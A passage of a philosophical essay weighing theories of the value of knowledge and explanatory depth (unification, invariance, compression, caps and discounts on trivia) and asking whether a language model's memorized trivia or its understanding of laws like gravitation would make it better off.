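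Pritchard could avoid the circularity by using his first reply to support his second. The virtuous inquirer would then prefer weighty truths because they contain more truth, and her preference would be a sign of their value rather than its source. But then the first reply alone would explain why weighty truths are more valuable. It is also easier to apply to a language model, which doesn't choose the text it learns from. A model may have learned a law and a phone number without preferring either, and one could still contain more truth than the other.

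### Whether a law contains what follows from it

If a law has a great deal of information compressed within it, it isn't obvious that someone who knows the law has all that information. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. It follows that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Someone who knows the law but has never considered this is only a moment's work away from it. The times of high tide at a particular harbour are another matter. They don't follow from the law at all without many more facts, about the Moon's orbit and the shape of the coast for example.

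The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared general propositions in science to a seed that contains a whole plant and all the plants that will ever descend from it. He thought we could bring out the contents of such a proposition instantly, whenever we liked. Treanor agrees with Reid that language compresses information, but not that we can easily unpack it. He also notices that Reid wavers on whether a word like "ellipse" compresses everything people have discovered about ellipses or everything there is to discover.

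If a truth contains everything there is to discover in it, and a knower gets credit for all of that, then a model that had stored the axioms of geometry would already know every theorem that follows from them, including some that no mathematician has proved. This is hard to believe, and Treanor has reason to reject it. He objects that, on the measure based on possible worlds, learning what follows from something you know would add nothing. His remark about sandstone supports the same conclusion, since the pamphlet doesn't contain everything there is to know about sandstone merely by including the word.

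But if a law doesn't contain its undiscovered consequences, those consequences can't explain why it contains more truth than a phone number for someone who hasn't worked them out. The similarity view suggests another explanation, though Treanor doesn't spell it out. Newton's law describes how any two bodies affect each other, so someone who knows it has a picture of the world that is right in one respect almost everywhere. Someone who knows a phone number has one small detail exactly right.

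On this view, a model that has stored Newton's law but never used it would have gained a good deal, and it would gain more by working out why there are tides. Hurka's relative generality and Kauppinen's standard both require more than storage.

### From value in inquiry to value in a life

Almost everything these philosophers say, like DePaul's comparison, is about what is valuable in inquiry and belief, not what is good for the believer. Veritism, as Greco quotes it, is a claim about what is good "from a purely epistemic point of view". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ernest Sosa often compares inquiry to coffee production. Great-tasting coffee may be the fundamental goal of coffee production, but nobody would argue that it is good in itself. Truth could likewise be the goal of inquiry without being good in itself. A hedonist could accept everything Treanor says about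 how much people know and still think that knowledge makes their lives better only if they enjoy it.

Treanor thinks you know more if you know that the universe expanded enormously just after the Big Bang than if you know that his shirt has an even number of threads. But he isn't claiming that the first piece of knowledge is more prudentially valuable, since that depends on who you are and what you want.

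To reach a conclusion about well-being from his view, we need a further premise, something like the claim that knowledge is good in itself for the one who has it, and better the more truth it contains. Hurka's idea that a mind does well to match the world gives this premise some support, and similarity seems a better measure of matching than the number of matches. Similarity also gives little weight to comparisons between serial numbers, since they make the knower's picture of the world barely more accurate. Hurka still counts truths, though he considers counting them by kinds.

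Even if Treanor is right about who knows more, the amount of truth may not be all that matters to how much good knowledge does you. Suppose you could learn either what your closest friend really thinks of you or the average density of the gas in a distant cluster of galaxies. The fact about the gas covers a vastly larger part of the universe, and may well do more to make your overall picture of it accurate. Yet few people would think it was the better one *for you* to know. Knowing what your friend thinks might benefit you by improving the friendship, and not simply as knowledge, but this explanation is less convincing for knowledge of your own failings, which Hooker ranks above general truths about physics.

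### What a model would gain from an encyclopedia

Treanor's artificial devices only make copies of apples, and he doesn't ask whether anything goes well or badly for them. But if a language model can fare well or badly and can know things, and if the further premise is true, then broad factual recall could be good for it. A model that had absorbed an encyclopedia would know much more than someone who had read only the pamphlet, and would be better off in that respect. It wouldn't need to explain any of the facts or fit them into an understanding of a fundamental subject, and many of them would be no deeper than the population of a village.

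The model would still have to know about the villages themselves. Treanor contrasts knowing that there are electrons with knowing that something is called an "electron" in English. A model that learned only which numbers tend to follow which names would know something about written text, but perhaps very little about where people live. It might be more like Jones with his tape measure than like Smith. If it also knew what a village is, roughly where each one is and what it means for 800 people to live there, its picture of the world would be a good deal more accurate.

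Treanor thinks that how faithfully someone represents the world depends on how much they get wrong as well as how much they get right, and he measures error by similarity too. Although each is one false belief, getting a village's population wrong by three would therefore do almost no harm, while believing that the Sun goes around the Earth would do much more.

People usually test how much a model knows by asking it questions and counting the right answers. Treanor considers a related proposal, that we measure how much truth someone has by how much it enables them to do, including which questions they can answer. He objects that we are no better at measuring abilities than at measuring truth, since we can't say where one ability ends and the next begins. On a test with a million questions about the serial numbers of kettles, a model that had memorized them would score far higher than one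 that could explain why ice floats. The score would depend on how the examiner had divided up the subject, so it would be a poor guide to which model knows more.

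## Whether generality, depth and fundamentality are the same thing

The law of gravitation is a convenient example of deep knowledge because it is general and fundamental and explains a great deal. Hurka and Kauppinen can therefore agree about it while caring about different properties. Other examples have some of these properties but not all, and then it matters which property is supposed to make a life better.

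"Everything is identical to itself" is completely general and explains nothing. Less trivial truths can also be general without being deep. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward 2003) discusses the fact that the radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. This fact has enormous scope, and physicists could use it to derive many others. But it would apparently not have held if the very early universe had been slightly different, and Hitchcock and Woodward deny that it is an explanatory generalization.

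A truth can also be deep and narrow. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two neural circuits, one shared by many animals, from snails to humans, and one found in only one species of snail. Generalizations about the widespread circuit cover far more animals, but those about the snail's circuit may hold under the same range of changes to the neurons. If so, they explain what the circuit does just as deeply.

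The most fundamental explanation is not always the deepest. The paper *Explanatory Depth* defends an account on which explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics. For instance, supply and demand explain why oil prices rise when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, and they would still explain it if oil were made of different particles. An explanation that traced every particle would be more fundamental, but it would be hard to learn from it what prices depend on.

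Finally, someone can know a fundamental truth but be unable to derive anything from it. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* repeats Thomas Kuhn's observation that students often know the statements of a theory, such as Newton's laws, but can't do the exercises at the end of the chapter. These students know something fundamental in both of Kauppinen's senses. They miss out on its value only because Kauppinen also requires them to grasp it.

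So we need an account of depth itself. Philosophers of science have developed several, and a simple example shows how they differ. A builder knows that things dropped from scaffolding accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and knows nothing else about gravity. An astronomer knows that this figure comes from Newton's formula

g = GM/r²

where M is the mass of the planet or moon, r is the distance from its centre and G is a constant. The Moon has about 1/81 of the Earth's mass and a little over a quarter of its radius, so the formula gives about 1.6 there. A stone that takes two seconds to fall from a roof on Earth would take about five seconds to fall the same distance on the Moon.

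| Where the stone falls | Builder's figure (m/s²) | Astronomer's figure (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the ground on Earth | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| One Earth radius above the ground | 9.8 | 2.45 |
| On the Moon | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| On an Earth with twice the mass and the same radius | 9.8 | 19.6 |

### Unification

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent phenomena we have to accept as brute facts. The laws of mechanics entail, at least approximately, Galileo's law of falling bodies, Kepler's laws of planetary motion and, if gases consist of molecules, the laws of gases. We then have one brute fact instead of several. The laws of mechanics don't have to be familiar or obvious. Friedman points out that most of us are familiar with refrigerators without understanding why they behave as they do.

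The builder would have to learn the surface gravity of the Earth, the Moon and Mars as three unrelated facts, while the astronomer can derive all three. But to do so she needs the mass and radius of each, which is two numbers per world instead of one. (Friedman counts laws, not particular facts, but a knower has to store both.) If she used the formula only for surface gravity, she would have more to remember than the builder. The formula saves her some memorization because she can use the same masses and radii to work out how gravity weakens with height, how fast a rocket must go to escape and how long a satellite takes to orbit. This supports Friedman's claim that understanding is global, so that we can't judge how much an explanation contributes by looking at it alone.

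Friedman's account has a problem with counting laws, much like the one Treanor raises about counting truths. We could join Galileo's and Kepler's laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman replies that someone could have good grounds for accepting Galileo's law, from timing falling balls, without having good grounds for accepting the conjunction, so the conjunction still counts as more than one law. *Explanation = Unification?* defends Friedman against one of Kitcher's objections but finds serious problems with Friedman's use of independent grounds.

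Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is roughly an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them in. For example, "World W has mass M and radius r, so things dropped at its surface accelerate at GM/r²" works for the Earth, the Moon and Mars. For Kitcher, the best set of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible, and the patterns must be stringent, meaning they put real restrictions on what can fill the blanks. Without this requirement, memorizing a telephone directory would count as unifying it. The pattern "The directory lists this number, so this is the number" yields every entry, but the same pattern works for a list of anything.

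Counting patterns also gives us a reason, which Hurka's arithmetic doesn't, to rank the law of gravitation above the missing horseshoe nail. A lost shoe explains a fall differently from how an undelivered message explains a defeat, so a chain of six explanations may need six patterns. Newton's law explains the motions of both planets and stones with the same few patterns.

Kitcher's criteria don't solve the problem of the kettles, though, because the manufacturer's numbering scheme yields a million serial numbers from a single stringent pattern. The criteria are also meant for comparing ways of organizing the same body of beliefs. We can use them to show that the scheme organizes someone's knowledge of kettles better than a list does, but not to decide whether that knowledge is worth less than knowledge of astronomy.

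Kitcher thinks that part of knowing a theory is having internalized its argument patterns, which the students who can't do the exercises haven't done. In a language model, we would look for a few procedures that it uses repeatedly. Kitcher also thinks that someone who accepts an explanation of Mars's path but rejects the same explanation for Venus has incoherent views about explanation. Similarly, if a model could apply the formula to the Earth and the Moon but not to an invented planet, we would have reason to doubt that it had internalized the pattern.

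### Invariance

Hitchcock and Woodward think that unification involves the wrong kind of generality. A law that covers more objects doesn't necessarily explain any one of them better. If we want to know why a ball took three seconds to fall, it helps to know how its fall would have differed if its situation had been different. It doesn't help to combine Galileo's law with a law about gases, even though the combination covers both balls and gases.

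Hitchcock and Woodward call a generalization invariant under a change if it would still hold after someone made that change. A deeper generalization is, other things equal, invariant under a wider range of changes. The builder's figure of 9.8 still holds when the height of the scaffolding changes, so it explains something. But it fails if the scaffolding is thousands of kilometres high or stands on the Moon. The astronomer's formula still holds in those cases because it includes mass and distance as variables. It therefore shows what the builder's figure depends on, and Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

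Depth in this sense can conflict with accuracy. Because the Earth spins and isn't a perfect sphere, a careful measurement at the building site gives a more accurate figure for that site than the simple formula does. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point about biology and the social sciences, where rules of thumb are often more accurate within their own areas than deeper theories.

Their account also explains what is wrong with some ways of getting right answers. They construct a version of Galileo's law that matches the real one at certain heights and is wrong everywhere in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day, and conclude that it explains nothing. Similarly, if a model had memorized fall times from 5, 10 and 20 metres because these are common in textbooks, but gave wild answers for 7 metres, its three correct answers would not be a sign of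 even shallow understanding.

Hitchcock and Woodward discuss David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. They agree that tracing causes further back improves an explanation, so on their account too, knowing the whole story of the horseshoe nail has some value. But each link in that story lets someone answer only one question about what would have happened otherwise. For example, the horse wouldn't have fallen if the shoe had stayed on. The formula for gravity lets them answer a separate question for every mass and every distance. Hurka's diagrams show how many steps an explanation has, but not how much anyone could learn from each one.

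Invariance also allows for degrees more easily than Kitcher's version of unification does. On Kitcher's account, a man's taking birth control pills doesn't explain his failure to become pregnant, because a rival explanation, his sex, belongs to a more unified set of explanations. Hitchcock and Woodward object that if a more unified rival is enough to disqualify an explanation, then Galileo's law explains nothing now that we have Newton's. A theory of well-being needs to avoid this result, since the builder presumably benefits from what he knows, even if the astronomer benefits more.

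Invariance requires that a knower can say what would happen if conditions changed. This is close to what Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, means by grasping a law. Someone can learn from a reliable teacher that force equals mass times acceleration without seeing how a change in one of these would change the others. Grimm suggests that the mind of a person who does see this mirrors the world more profoundly.

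Asking a model about changed conditions is therefore a better test than asking it to state the law, but the questions have to be new. Grimm recalls Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who agrees to write down any number of statements of the form "If these premises are true, the conclusion must be true", and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. A model could likewise have stored "Things fall more slowly on the Moon" along with a thousand similar sentences. Predicting well isn't enough either. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted orbits well but didn't apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks.

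### Compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, proposes that to understand something is to have a small core of information about it and the ability to generate the rest from that core. One person understands a subject better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. To measure length, Wilkenfeld borrows a principle from statistics, on which the best description of some data is the one that minimizes

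L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of a general hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the length of what we must add to H to recover the data D. If a sequence of a million digits alternates between 0 and 1, we can replace it with a short rule and the first digit.

By this measure, the builder does well. He can use "9.8" and a rule relating distance to time to work out how long a brick takes to fall from any floor. For Wilkenfeld, how well someone understands something depends on the context. The astronomer's longer formula gives her no advantage if only fall times near the ground matter, but she can work out far more fall times than the builder if those anywhere matter.

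Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire proof in logic to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a fairly trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician doesn't need to memorize the proof, because she can reconstruct it from a few main points and her general knowledge of how such proofs go. This suggests testing a model by removing one of its stored facts and seeing whether it can recover the fact from what is left.

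Memorizing the facts about a subject doesn't count against understanding it. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he also understands multiplication, since he can get the same results by repeated addition. Similarly, a model that had memorized the surface gravity of every planet could still understand gravity if it could also work out the figures.

The obvious objection is that compression is easy for a machine. An ordinary file-compression program can shrink an encyclopedia to a fraction of its size and restore every word, and nobody thinks the program understands the encyclopedia. The objection is more pressing for language models, because training a model to predict text in effect trains it to compress text. The model's training penalty is also the number of bits an ideal code would need to record the actual continuation.

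Wilkenfeld accepts that not every kind of compression is understanding. A computer might encode a proof by exploiting patterns in its strings of symbols, but he thinks people would hardly ever do this. His theory is about what understanding consists in for people, and he suggests that understanding may be characteristically human. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of human understanding, but it doesn't extend to language models, which may well compress in ways that people don't.

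A better reply draws on the rest of Wilkenfeld's definition, which requires the core to generate useful information about the subject. He also says that real understanding includes being able to apply the information one has to new cases. The file-compression program only gives back the text someone put into it, so it can't work out how fast a stone would fall on a planet the encyclopedia doesn't mention.

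This reply is still too permissive, because a rule for calculating the heights of flagpoles from their shadows is short and works for new flagpoles. For subjects like physics, we can fix this by borrowing from Hitchcock and Woodward and requiring the core to give correct answers about what would happen if someone changed things. The shadow rule fails this test because moving a lamp to lengthen the shadow doesn't make the flagpole taller. A model that passed it for planets of any mass and radius would have compressed something about gravity, not merely the sentences people write about it. *Compressing Graphs* makes the related proposal that what we grasp when we understand something has the form of a network we can compress.

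Wilkenfeld wouldn't want to require causal information for all understanding, since we understand mathematics, where nothing causes anything. But Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that some mathematical explanations also show how things would have been different. For example, the stability of planetary orbits depends on how many dimensions space-time has, even though nobody could intervene to change that number.

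On Wilkenfeld's view, depth may also depend partly on who is doing the understanding. A single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), is enough to build all of elementary logic. A system that uses only this connective is more unified than the usual ones, but most people find it harder to understand, and Wilkenfeld says that for most of us it is a matter of brute memorization. A machine might understand it as easily as the usual systems. If so, the same axioms could give a model more understanding than they give us.

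### Which account suits Hurka and which suits Kauppinen

Hurka's relative generality is closest to unification, since both give a truth credit for how many others it explains. His extra credit for explaining truths of different kinds also fits Friedman's example of mechanics, which brings together gases, planets and falling bodies. But if we extend Friedman's idea to Hurka's diagrams, we count the truths left unexplained instead. Every connected arrangement of seven truths in those diagrams leaves one unexplained, as does the chain. This way of counting removes the chain's implausible advantage, but it also removes the advantage of Hurka's third diagram.

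Intrinsic generality is a matter of scope, and Hitchcock and Woodward think greater scope doesn't in itself make an explanation deeper. Hurka can still value intrinsic generality, but he needs a reason other than depth, such as the idea that it is good for a mind to match more of the world.

Invariance fits Kauppinen's account of grasping a subject, since his car-engine example depends on the kind of ability Hitchcock and Woodward have in mind. But Kauppinen also thinks that reason aims at a single comprehensive model of what exists, which is much closer to unification. Someone might know exactly how the snail's circuit would respond to every change and still have added little to such a model. Kauppinen could say that she reasons well and grasps her subject, but that the subject is shallow.

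Compression fits Kauppinen's account better than Hurka's, because Kauppinen doesn't require people to believe everything their understanding would let them explain. Suppose the astronomer has used her formula to explain a hundred fall times and remembers them all. By Hurka's simplest arithmetic, her 101 truths and 100 explanations score 201. If she then forgets the fall times because she can work them out again, she scores 1 on the present-time view. By Wilkenfeld's standard, she understands falling bodies as well as before, and a model that discarded every fact it could rederive would lose no understanding either.

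## Whether enough trivial knowledge can add up to a better life

A model that discarded every fact it could work out from others would still have to keep some trivia, such as the populations of villages. Kauppinen thinks such facts have no value by themselves. Hurka gives each of them a little value, and a model can hold a great many. On his view, whether that model is better off than one that understands physics depends on how the small amounts add up.

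By Hurka's simplest arithmetic, they add up quickly. Suppose we extend his third diagram from three levels to ten, so that one truth explains two, each of those explains two more, and so on. The tree has 1,023 truths. Each level scores 1,024 minus the number of truths on it, so the total is

10 × 1,024 − 1,023 = 9,217

Someone might need years to understand that much, yet 9,218 isolated facts, which a small town's telephone directory might contain, would score more. Rearranging the 1,023 truths could raise their score, but enough isolated facts would still exceed it. The highest-scoring arrangement, a single chain, would score 523,776, which is less than the score for knowing the populations of a million villages.

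### A repugnant conclusion about knowledge

Adding up the welfare of whole populations raises a similar problem. Derek Parfit argued that simple addition leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that for any good world there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. Jennifer Carr pointed out that the same reasoning applies to beliefs. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Talbot compares near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of guesses, each barely better than chance, about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary place and time. If every bit of accuracy adds value, enough guesses must be better than the wisdom. Talbot thinks this is obviously false. His judgment doesn't depend on the wisdom being useful, since he would say the same about elegant theorems with no practical use.

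Unlike these guesses, the model's trivia may be certain knowledge, such as the population of a village, so we can't dismiss it as too uncertain to count. But Talbot's solution would cover both cases, because he concludes that being accurate about some propositions has no, or almost no, epistemic value.

If the values of individual facts simply add up, enough trivia will outweigh deep understanding, even if each trivial fact has almost no value. For example, if each fact is worth a millionth of a unit, about nine billion of them outweigh the ten-level tree. To avoid that result, trivia must be worth nothing, or each new item must be worth less than the last, or no amount of trivia must ever outweigh understanding.

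Talbot also considers two quicker solutions. One is to judge a set of beliefs by its average accuracy, but then someone who was certain of one truth and had no other opinions would do as well as someone omniscient. Averaging the scores in Hurka's diagrams creates a different problem. The seven truths in his third diagram score 17, an average of about 2.4. If the person who knows them overhears a batting average, the total rises to 18 but the average falls to 2.25, so the extra knowledge would make her worse off.

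The other quick solution denies that we can compare the value of sets of beliefs about different things. Talbot replies that we clearly can when the difference is large enough, since omniscience is better than certainty about one truth. Besides, people who reject the repugnant conclusion already make such a comparison, because they think that human wisdom is better than the guesses.

Some people may accept that enough trivia outweighs understanding. Hurka notes that hedonists and desire theorists often use the same model, counting pleasures or fulfilled desires and weighting them by intensity. A hedonist who does this has to say that enough mild pleasures outweigh any great one, so the problem isn't limited to knowledge. But a theory that ranks knowing a telephone directory above knowing physics fails to explain the difference between trivial and deep knowledge, which was its purpose.

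### A threshold for significance

The simplest way to stop trivia from adding up is to set a threshold of significance, below which knowledge adds nothing to a life. Hurka says that Gwen Bradford holds something like this about achievements. He allows that people who prefer a threshold can add one to his account, but he doesn't want one himself, because a large number of items just below it would then be worth less in total than a single item just above it.

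Suppose, for example, that a truth counts only if its knower has used it to explain another. A million isolated facts then score nothing. Kauppinen mentions Adam Carter and Emma Gordon's example of someone who easily understands why a dryer isn't working, because she sees that it is unplugged. Knowing that the dryer is unplugged passes the test and scores 2 units, which is more than knowing the populations of all the million villages scores.

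We could soften the objection by letting value rise gradually from zero at the threshold. An item just above it would then be worth hardly anything, so it would be less strange for that item to outweigh many items just below. But items slightly above the threshold would still add up. Even with the sharp threshold, the ten-level tree scores 8,705, because the 512 truths at the bottom no longer count. Someone who had made 4,353 separate observations like the one about the dryer would score 8,706. Enough knowledge of household repairs could therefore still outweigh knowledge of physics, although telephone numbers no longer could.

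Kauppinen's view also has a threshold, since understanding a subject counts in full only if the subject is fundamental enough. Hurka's objection seems weaker against Kauppinen's other distinction, between grasping a subject and merely holding facts. It is odd for a tiny difference in significance to matter so much, but less odd for an ability to explain things to have a value that a list of numbers lacks. Still, people grasp subjects to different degrees, and it isn't clear where the value should start for someone who only half understands how a dryer works.

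### Discounts for facts of the same kind

Hurka makes another proposal that applies here, though he introduces it to solve a different problem. Anyone who knows one truth seems to know infinitely many trivial variants of it too, so everyone's total knowledge might be infinite. He suggests dividing truths into a large but finite number of kinds, with each further truth of a kind adding either no value or an amount that falls rapidly towards zero. The value of someone's knowledge would then depend mostly on how many kinds of truth they know.

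If each further truth of a kind is worth half as much as the one before, knowing the number of blades of grass on *n* lawns is worth

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

which is always less than 2 units. Ten lawns are worth about 1.998, and a billion lawns are worth hardly any more. Unlike a threshold, the discount gives every count some value, so the grass-counter always gains by learning another.

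A discount like this would be objectionable in population ethics, where it would mean that a person's happiness mattered less because many other people were already happy. Talbot makes a related point about averages. He thinks they appeal to us in ethics because we care about equality or fairness between people, but we don't need to be fair to propositions. If the facts a model knows benefit anyone, they all benefit that same model, so discounting the later ones doesn't wrong anyone.

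For the same reason, trading depth for quantity may be more acceptable between lives than within one. According to Moore (2024), in *Event Summary*, Hurka thinks the state should promote the total value of knowledge and achievement, so many less general instances spread across the population may be better than more significant ones among a privileged few. Someone could agree because the extra knowledge benefits all those people, and still deny that the same number of items in a single life would make that life better than a physicist's.

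The discount works well for grass because the counts are all alike, but a language model's trivia is much more varied. It may include kettle serial numbers, postmasters' birthdays, the plots of forgotten novels and the opening hours of museums that have since closed. One fact from each of 9,218 kinds would still outweigh the ten-level tree. Fewer kinds would be enough if the model knew several facts of each, such as 14 facts from each of 4,609 kinds.

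The discount may also make the tree worth less. If all its truths belong to one kind, knowing them adds less than 2 units altogether. If we discount explanations in the same way, the explanations given by each of the 511 explanatory truths add less than 2 units. The whole tree is then worth less than 1,024 units, so 1,024 facts of different kinds would be worth more. Hurka wants diversity to count, but this rule favours someone who knows many unrelated facts over a specialist who understands one subject thoroughly.

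### How finely to divide the kinds

How much a model gains from trivia now depends on what counts as a kind. Suppose a model has memorized a table of a million villages, with fifty facts about each, including its population, its elevation and the year its church was built. The whole table is worth less than 100 units if each column is a kind, but almost 2 million if each village is.

Hurka doesn't think nature determines the right way to divide truths. He says the choice reflects a value judgement, either that it is better to know a greater variety of truths or perhaps that knowing two propositions is hardly better than knowing one when the same facts make both true. The second judgement doesn't cover the villages, since different facts make each population figure true. For explanations, Hurka groups truths by topic, but the village and the column both look like topics.

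Someone already sure that the table was worth little could choose columns for that reason. The discount would then reflect her view of the table without independently supporting it. A less arbitrary method might be to use Kitcher's patterns of argument and put two facts in the same kind if the same pattern could explain both. Work, land and migration explain the populations of many villages in similar ways, so population figures would largely form one kind, and dates of churches another.

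That would favour columns, and it fits Hurka's emphasis on explanation. But there would still be many kinds. The history of a surname and the failure of a kettle factory call for different explanations, and a model trained on much of the web has seen text on thousands of such subjects. We could put all isolated facts into a single kind, but they would have nothing in common except being isolated, and the discount would only limit how much trivia can contribute.

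### Caps and rankings

It may be better to impose that limit openly. In Hurka's formula, we could cap *n*, the credit for truths known, at 100 units, for example, without capping *e*, the credit for explanations. No number of isolated facts would then be worth more than 100. A five-level tree of 31 truths scores 129, so it would outscore any collection of isolated facts. A four-level tree scores only 49, so fifty isolated facts would still outscore it, but that is easier to accept than a directory outscoring all of physics.

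Hurka thinks the value of intrinsic generality has an upper limit, so he can't object to upper limits as such. He would probably object to a cap beyond which new knowledge adds nothing, because he thinks gaining an item of knowledge without losing any improves your cognitive state. If the total instead approached 100 ever more slowly, each new fact would still add something.

The cap needs a justification, though. If knowledge is good because it matches the mind to the world, the millionth fact matches as well as the first, so it is unclear why it should add less. Perfectionists might have a better answer, because remembering is one capacity among several, and someone who has already exercised it a great deal may gain little by exercising it further. The cap also doesn't reduce the million units that the kettle numbering scheme gets through *e*, so it works better together with a discount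 for explaining similar things.

A stricter view ranks understanding above trivia, so we compare two knowers' isolated facts only when they understand equally much. Trivia would then have some value, but no amount of it could make up for the smallest loss of understanding. Someone could get the same effect by giving each trivial fact an infinitesimal value, so small that no finite number of such facts adds up to any ordinary amount of value.

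The person with the unplugged dryer is a problem here too, because her one explanation would outrank every unconnected fact in an encyclopedia. We could reserve the higher rank for deeper understanding, but depth comes in degrees. We can imagine a long series of subjects, from gravitation to village populations, each only slightly shallower than the one before. It seems that enough knowledge of each subject could make up for losing a given amount of knowledge of the one before it. If so, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough knowledge of village populations could make up for losing knowledge of gravitation. Defenders of the ranking must say that at some step no amount would be enough, and Hurka's objection to thresholds applies there.

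Of these devices, a gradual cap combined with a discount for similar explanations seems to have the fewest strange results. A model gets some benefit from its trivia, but the benefit does not grow without limit as the model remembers more. The level of the cap is a matter of judgement, and a high enough cap would make little difference to any real comparison.

### When learning trivia costs nothing

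Hurka has a practical reason for not worrying much about the value he gives to trivia. He says that trying to learn it will almost always be counterproductive, because it almost always keeps you from doing something better. For example, someone who spends an afternoon counting blades of grass could have spent it learning why there are tides.

This is plausible, but Hurka's simplest arithmetic doesn't support it. Suppose someone can memorize one telephone number a minute and remember them all. She will know 9,218 of them after about 154 hours, or less than four weeks of full-time work. Few students could build a ten-level tree of explanations in that time, so by this measure memorizing the directory is a much better use of a month than studying physics. To avoid this result, Hurka has to either apply the discount for facts of the same kind or change the values in his arithmetic. The discount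 would help less if she memorized an almanac instead, because it contains facts of many kinds.

Opportunity cost is also a reason only against *seeking* trivia, not against having it. People often pick up trivia without effort, such as the words of an advertising jingle they would rather forget. Hurka's account implies that knowing the jingle makes them very slightly better off in one respect. It may also make them worse off in others, if they can't get it out of their heads.

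Nearly all of a language model's trivia is more like the jingle than like the afternoon on the lawn, because the model doesn't decide to read about kettles or give up an evening to do so. If storing another serial number takes almost no time and displaces nothing, the practical objection disappears. But a stored fact might use up room the model could have used for something better, and the company could have trained it on a physics textbook instead of a parts catalogue. In that case, the model could be worse off than it might have been, even though it made no bad choice.

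This affects how much we should trust our own reactions to trivia. For most of history, counting the blades of grass on a lawn has taken a long time. Perhaps people judge the number worthless partly because learning it is never worth the effort. If so, their judgement is a poor guide to its value for a mind that can learn it effortlessly. On the other hand, most of us don't feel that overhearing a batting average makes our lives better, even though it takes no effort. This is weak evidence against its value, since few people could tell the difference between no benefit and a tiny one.

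### Whether trivial errors make a life worse

A model that recalls a million village populations will get some of them wrong. In *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014), Shelly Kagan asks what opposite of knowledge lowers well-being in the way that knowledge raises it. Ignorance seems to be the wrong answer. Kauppinen, following Kagan, distinguishes bads that are merely the absence of a good, which contribute zero, from robust bads, which make a life worse. Not knowing a village's population is at most the absence of a good.

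False belief is a more likely candidate. According to Kauppinen, Kagan holds that all false beliefs are bad for you, and that unjustified ones are worse. Hurka (2020) holds that a false belief is no worse than having no belief on the topic, unless it is also unjustified. In that case it is bad because the believer has "flouted rather than followed rational norms". Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, distinguishes two ways a belief can lack justification: there is too little evidence for it, or there is evidence against it. He agrees with Kagan that a false belief held against the evidence is the worst state. He explains this by appealing to reason, since such a believer is able to respond to the evidence but doesn't.

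These distinctions matter for a model, though none of these philosophers discusses one. Suppose a model says that 812 people live in a village of 815. If the only page about the village contained a misprint, the model's belief may be justified, if a model can have justified beliefs at all, and Hurka would say it does the model no harm. If there was no page and the model produced a plausible number, it has too little evidence for its belief, or probably has no belief about the village if the number changes each time someone asks. The model seems to believe against the evidence only in a third case, where three censuses in its training data gave 815 and one careless post gave 812. Even then, it is doubtful that the model weighed the evidence and went wrong, as a person might.

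If Kagan is right that every false belief does some harm, the model's trivia could make it worse off overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a simple way to score beliefs, which adds *R* for each truth and subtracts *W* for each falsehood. It is a measure of epistemic value, but we can borrow it for well-being. If a share *p* of the model's beliefs about villages are true, they make it worse off on balance when

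*W*/*R* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

If nine in ten of an AI's trivial beliefs are true, they make its life worse overall only if an error is more than nine times as bad as a truth is good. If only half are true, as might happen with beliefs about very obscure villages, errors need only be slightly worse than truths are good.

It would be strange to discount trivial truths but not trivial errors. If any number of correct counts of blades of grass is worth less than 2 units, and each wrong count subtracts a full unit, then two mistakes would outweigh a lifetime of accurate counting. Whatever makes a trivial truth worth little should presumably make a trivial error matter little too. An isolated fact explains nothing, so a mistake about it doesn't spoil any explanations. And if trivial truths are worth nothing, it is hard to see why failing to have one should do any harm. Talbot identifies a related problem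 in epistemology. If accuracy about some propositions has no value, then the usual arguments from accuracy can't show that everyone should have consistent degrees of confidence in them.

Kauppinen thinks we are harmed when we both reason badly about a subject and fail to grasp it, even if the subject is shallow. He denies that false beliefs are bad for anyone in themselves. A model that merely misremembers a population hasn't reasoned about it, so it hasn't failed in this way. He adds that reaching a wrong answer is worse than reaching none, so a model that estimated the population by a muddled argument and got it wrong would be slightly worse off than if it had never tried.

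How bad a false belief is for someone may also depend on its subject. Mathison discusses a 2010 essay in which Hurka considers Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people convincing illusions while they float in a tank. Someone in the tank might believe that he has just won the World Series. Hurka thinks false beliefs like this, about one's own place in the world, are a positive evil, and are worse than the corresponding true beliefs are good. He thinks the reverse is true of scientific beliefs, since knowing the laws of nature is a significant good, but Aristotle's mistakes about physics did little or nothing to make his life worse.

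A false belief about a village's population is much more like Aristotle's mistakes in physics than like the illusion in the tank. But suppose that a model gives the wrong figure and also falsely believes that it has just looked it up. That second belief is about the model's own actions. Hurka was writing about what is good or bad from anyone's point of view, but Mathison thinks the distinction plausibly applies to well-being too. If it does, and if a model can have beliefs about itself, the false belief about the search could be worse for the model than thousands of false beliefs about populations.

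## What language models memorize and what general principles they use

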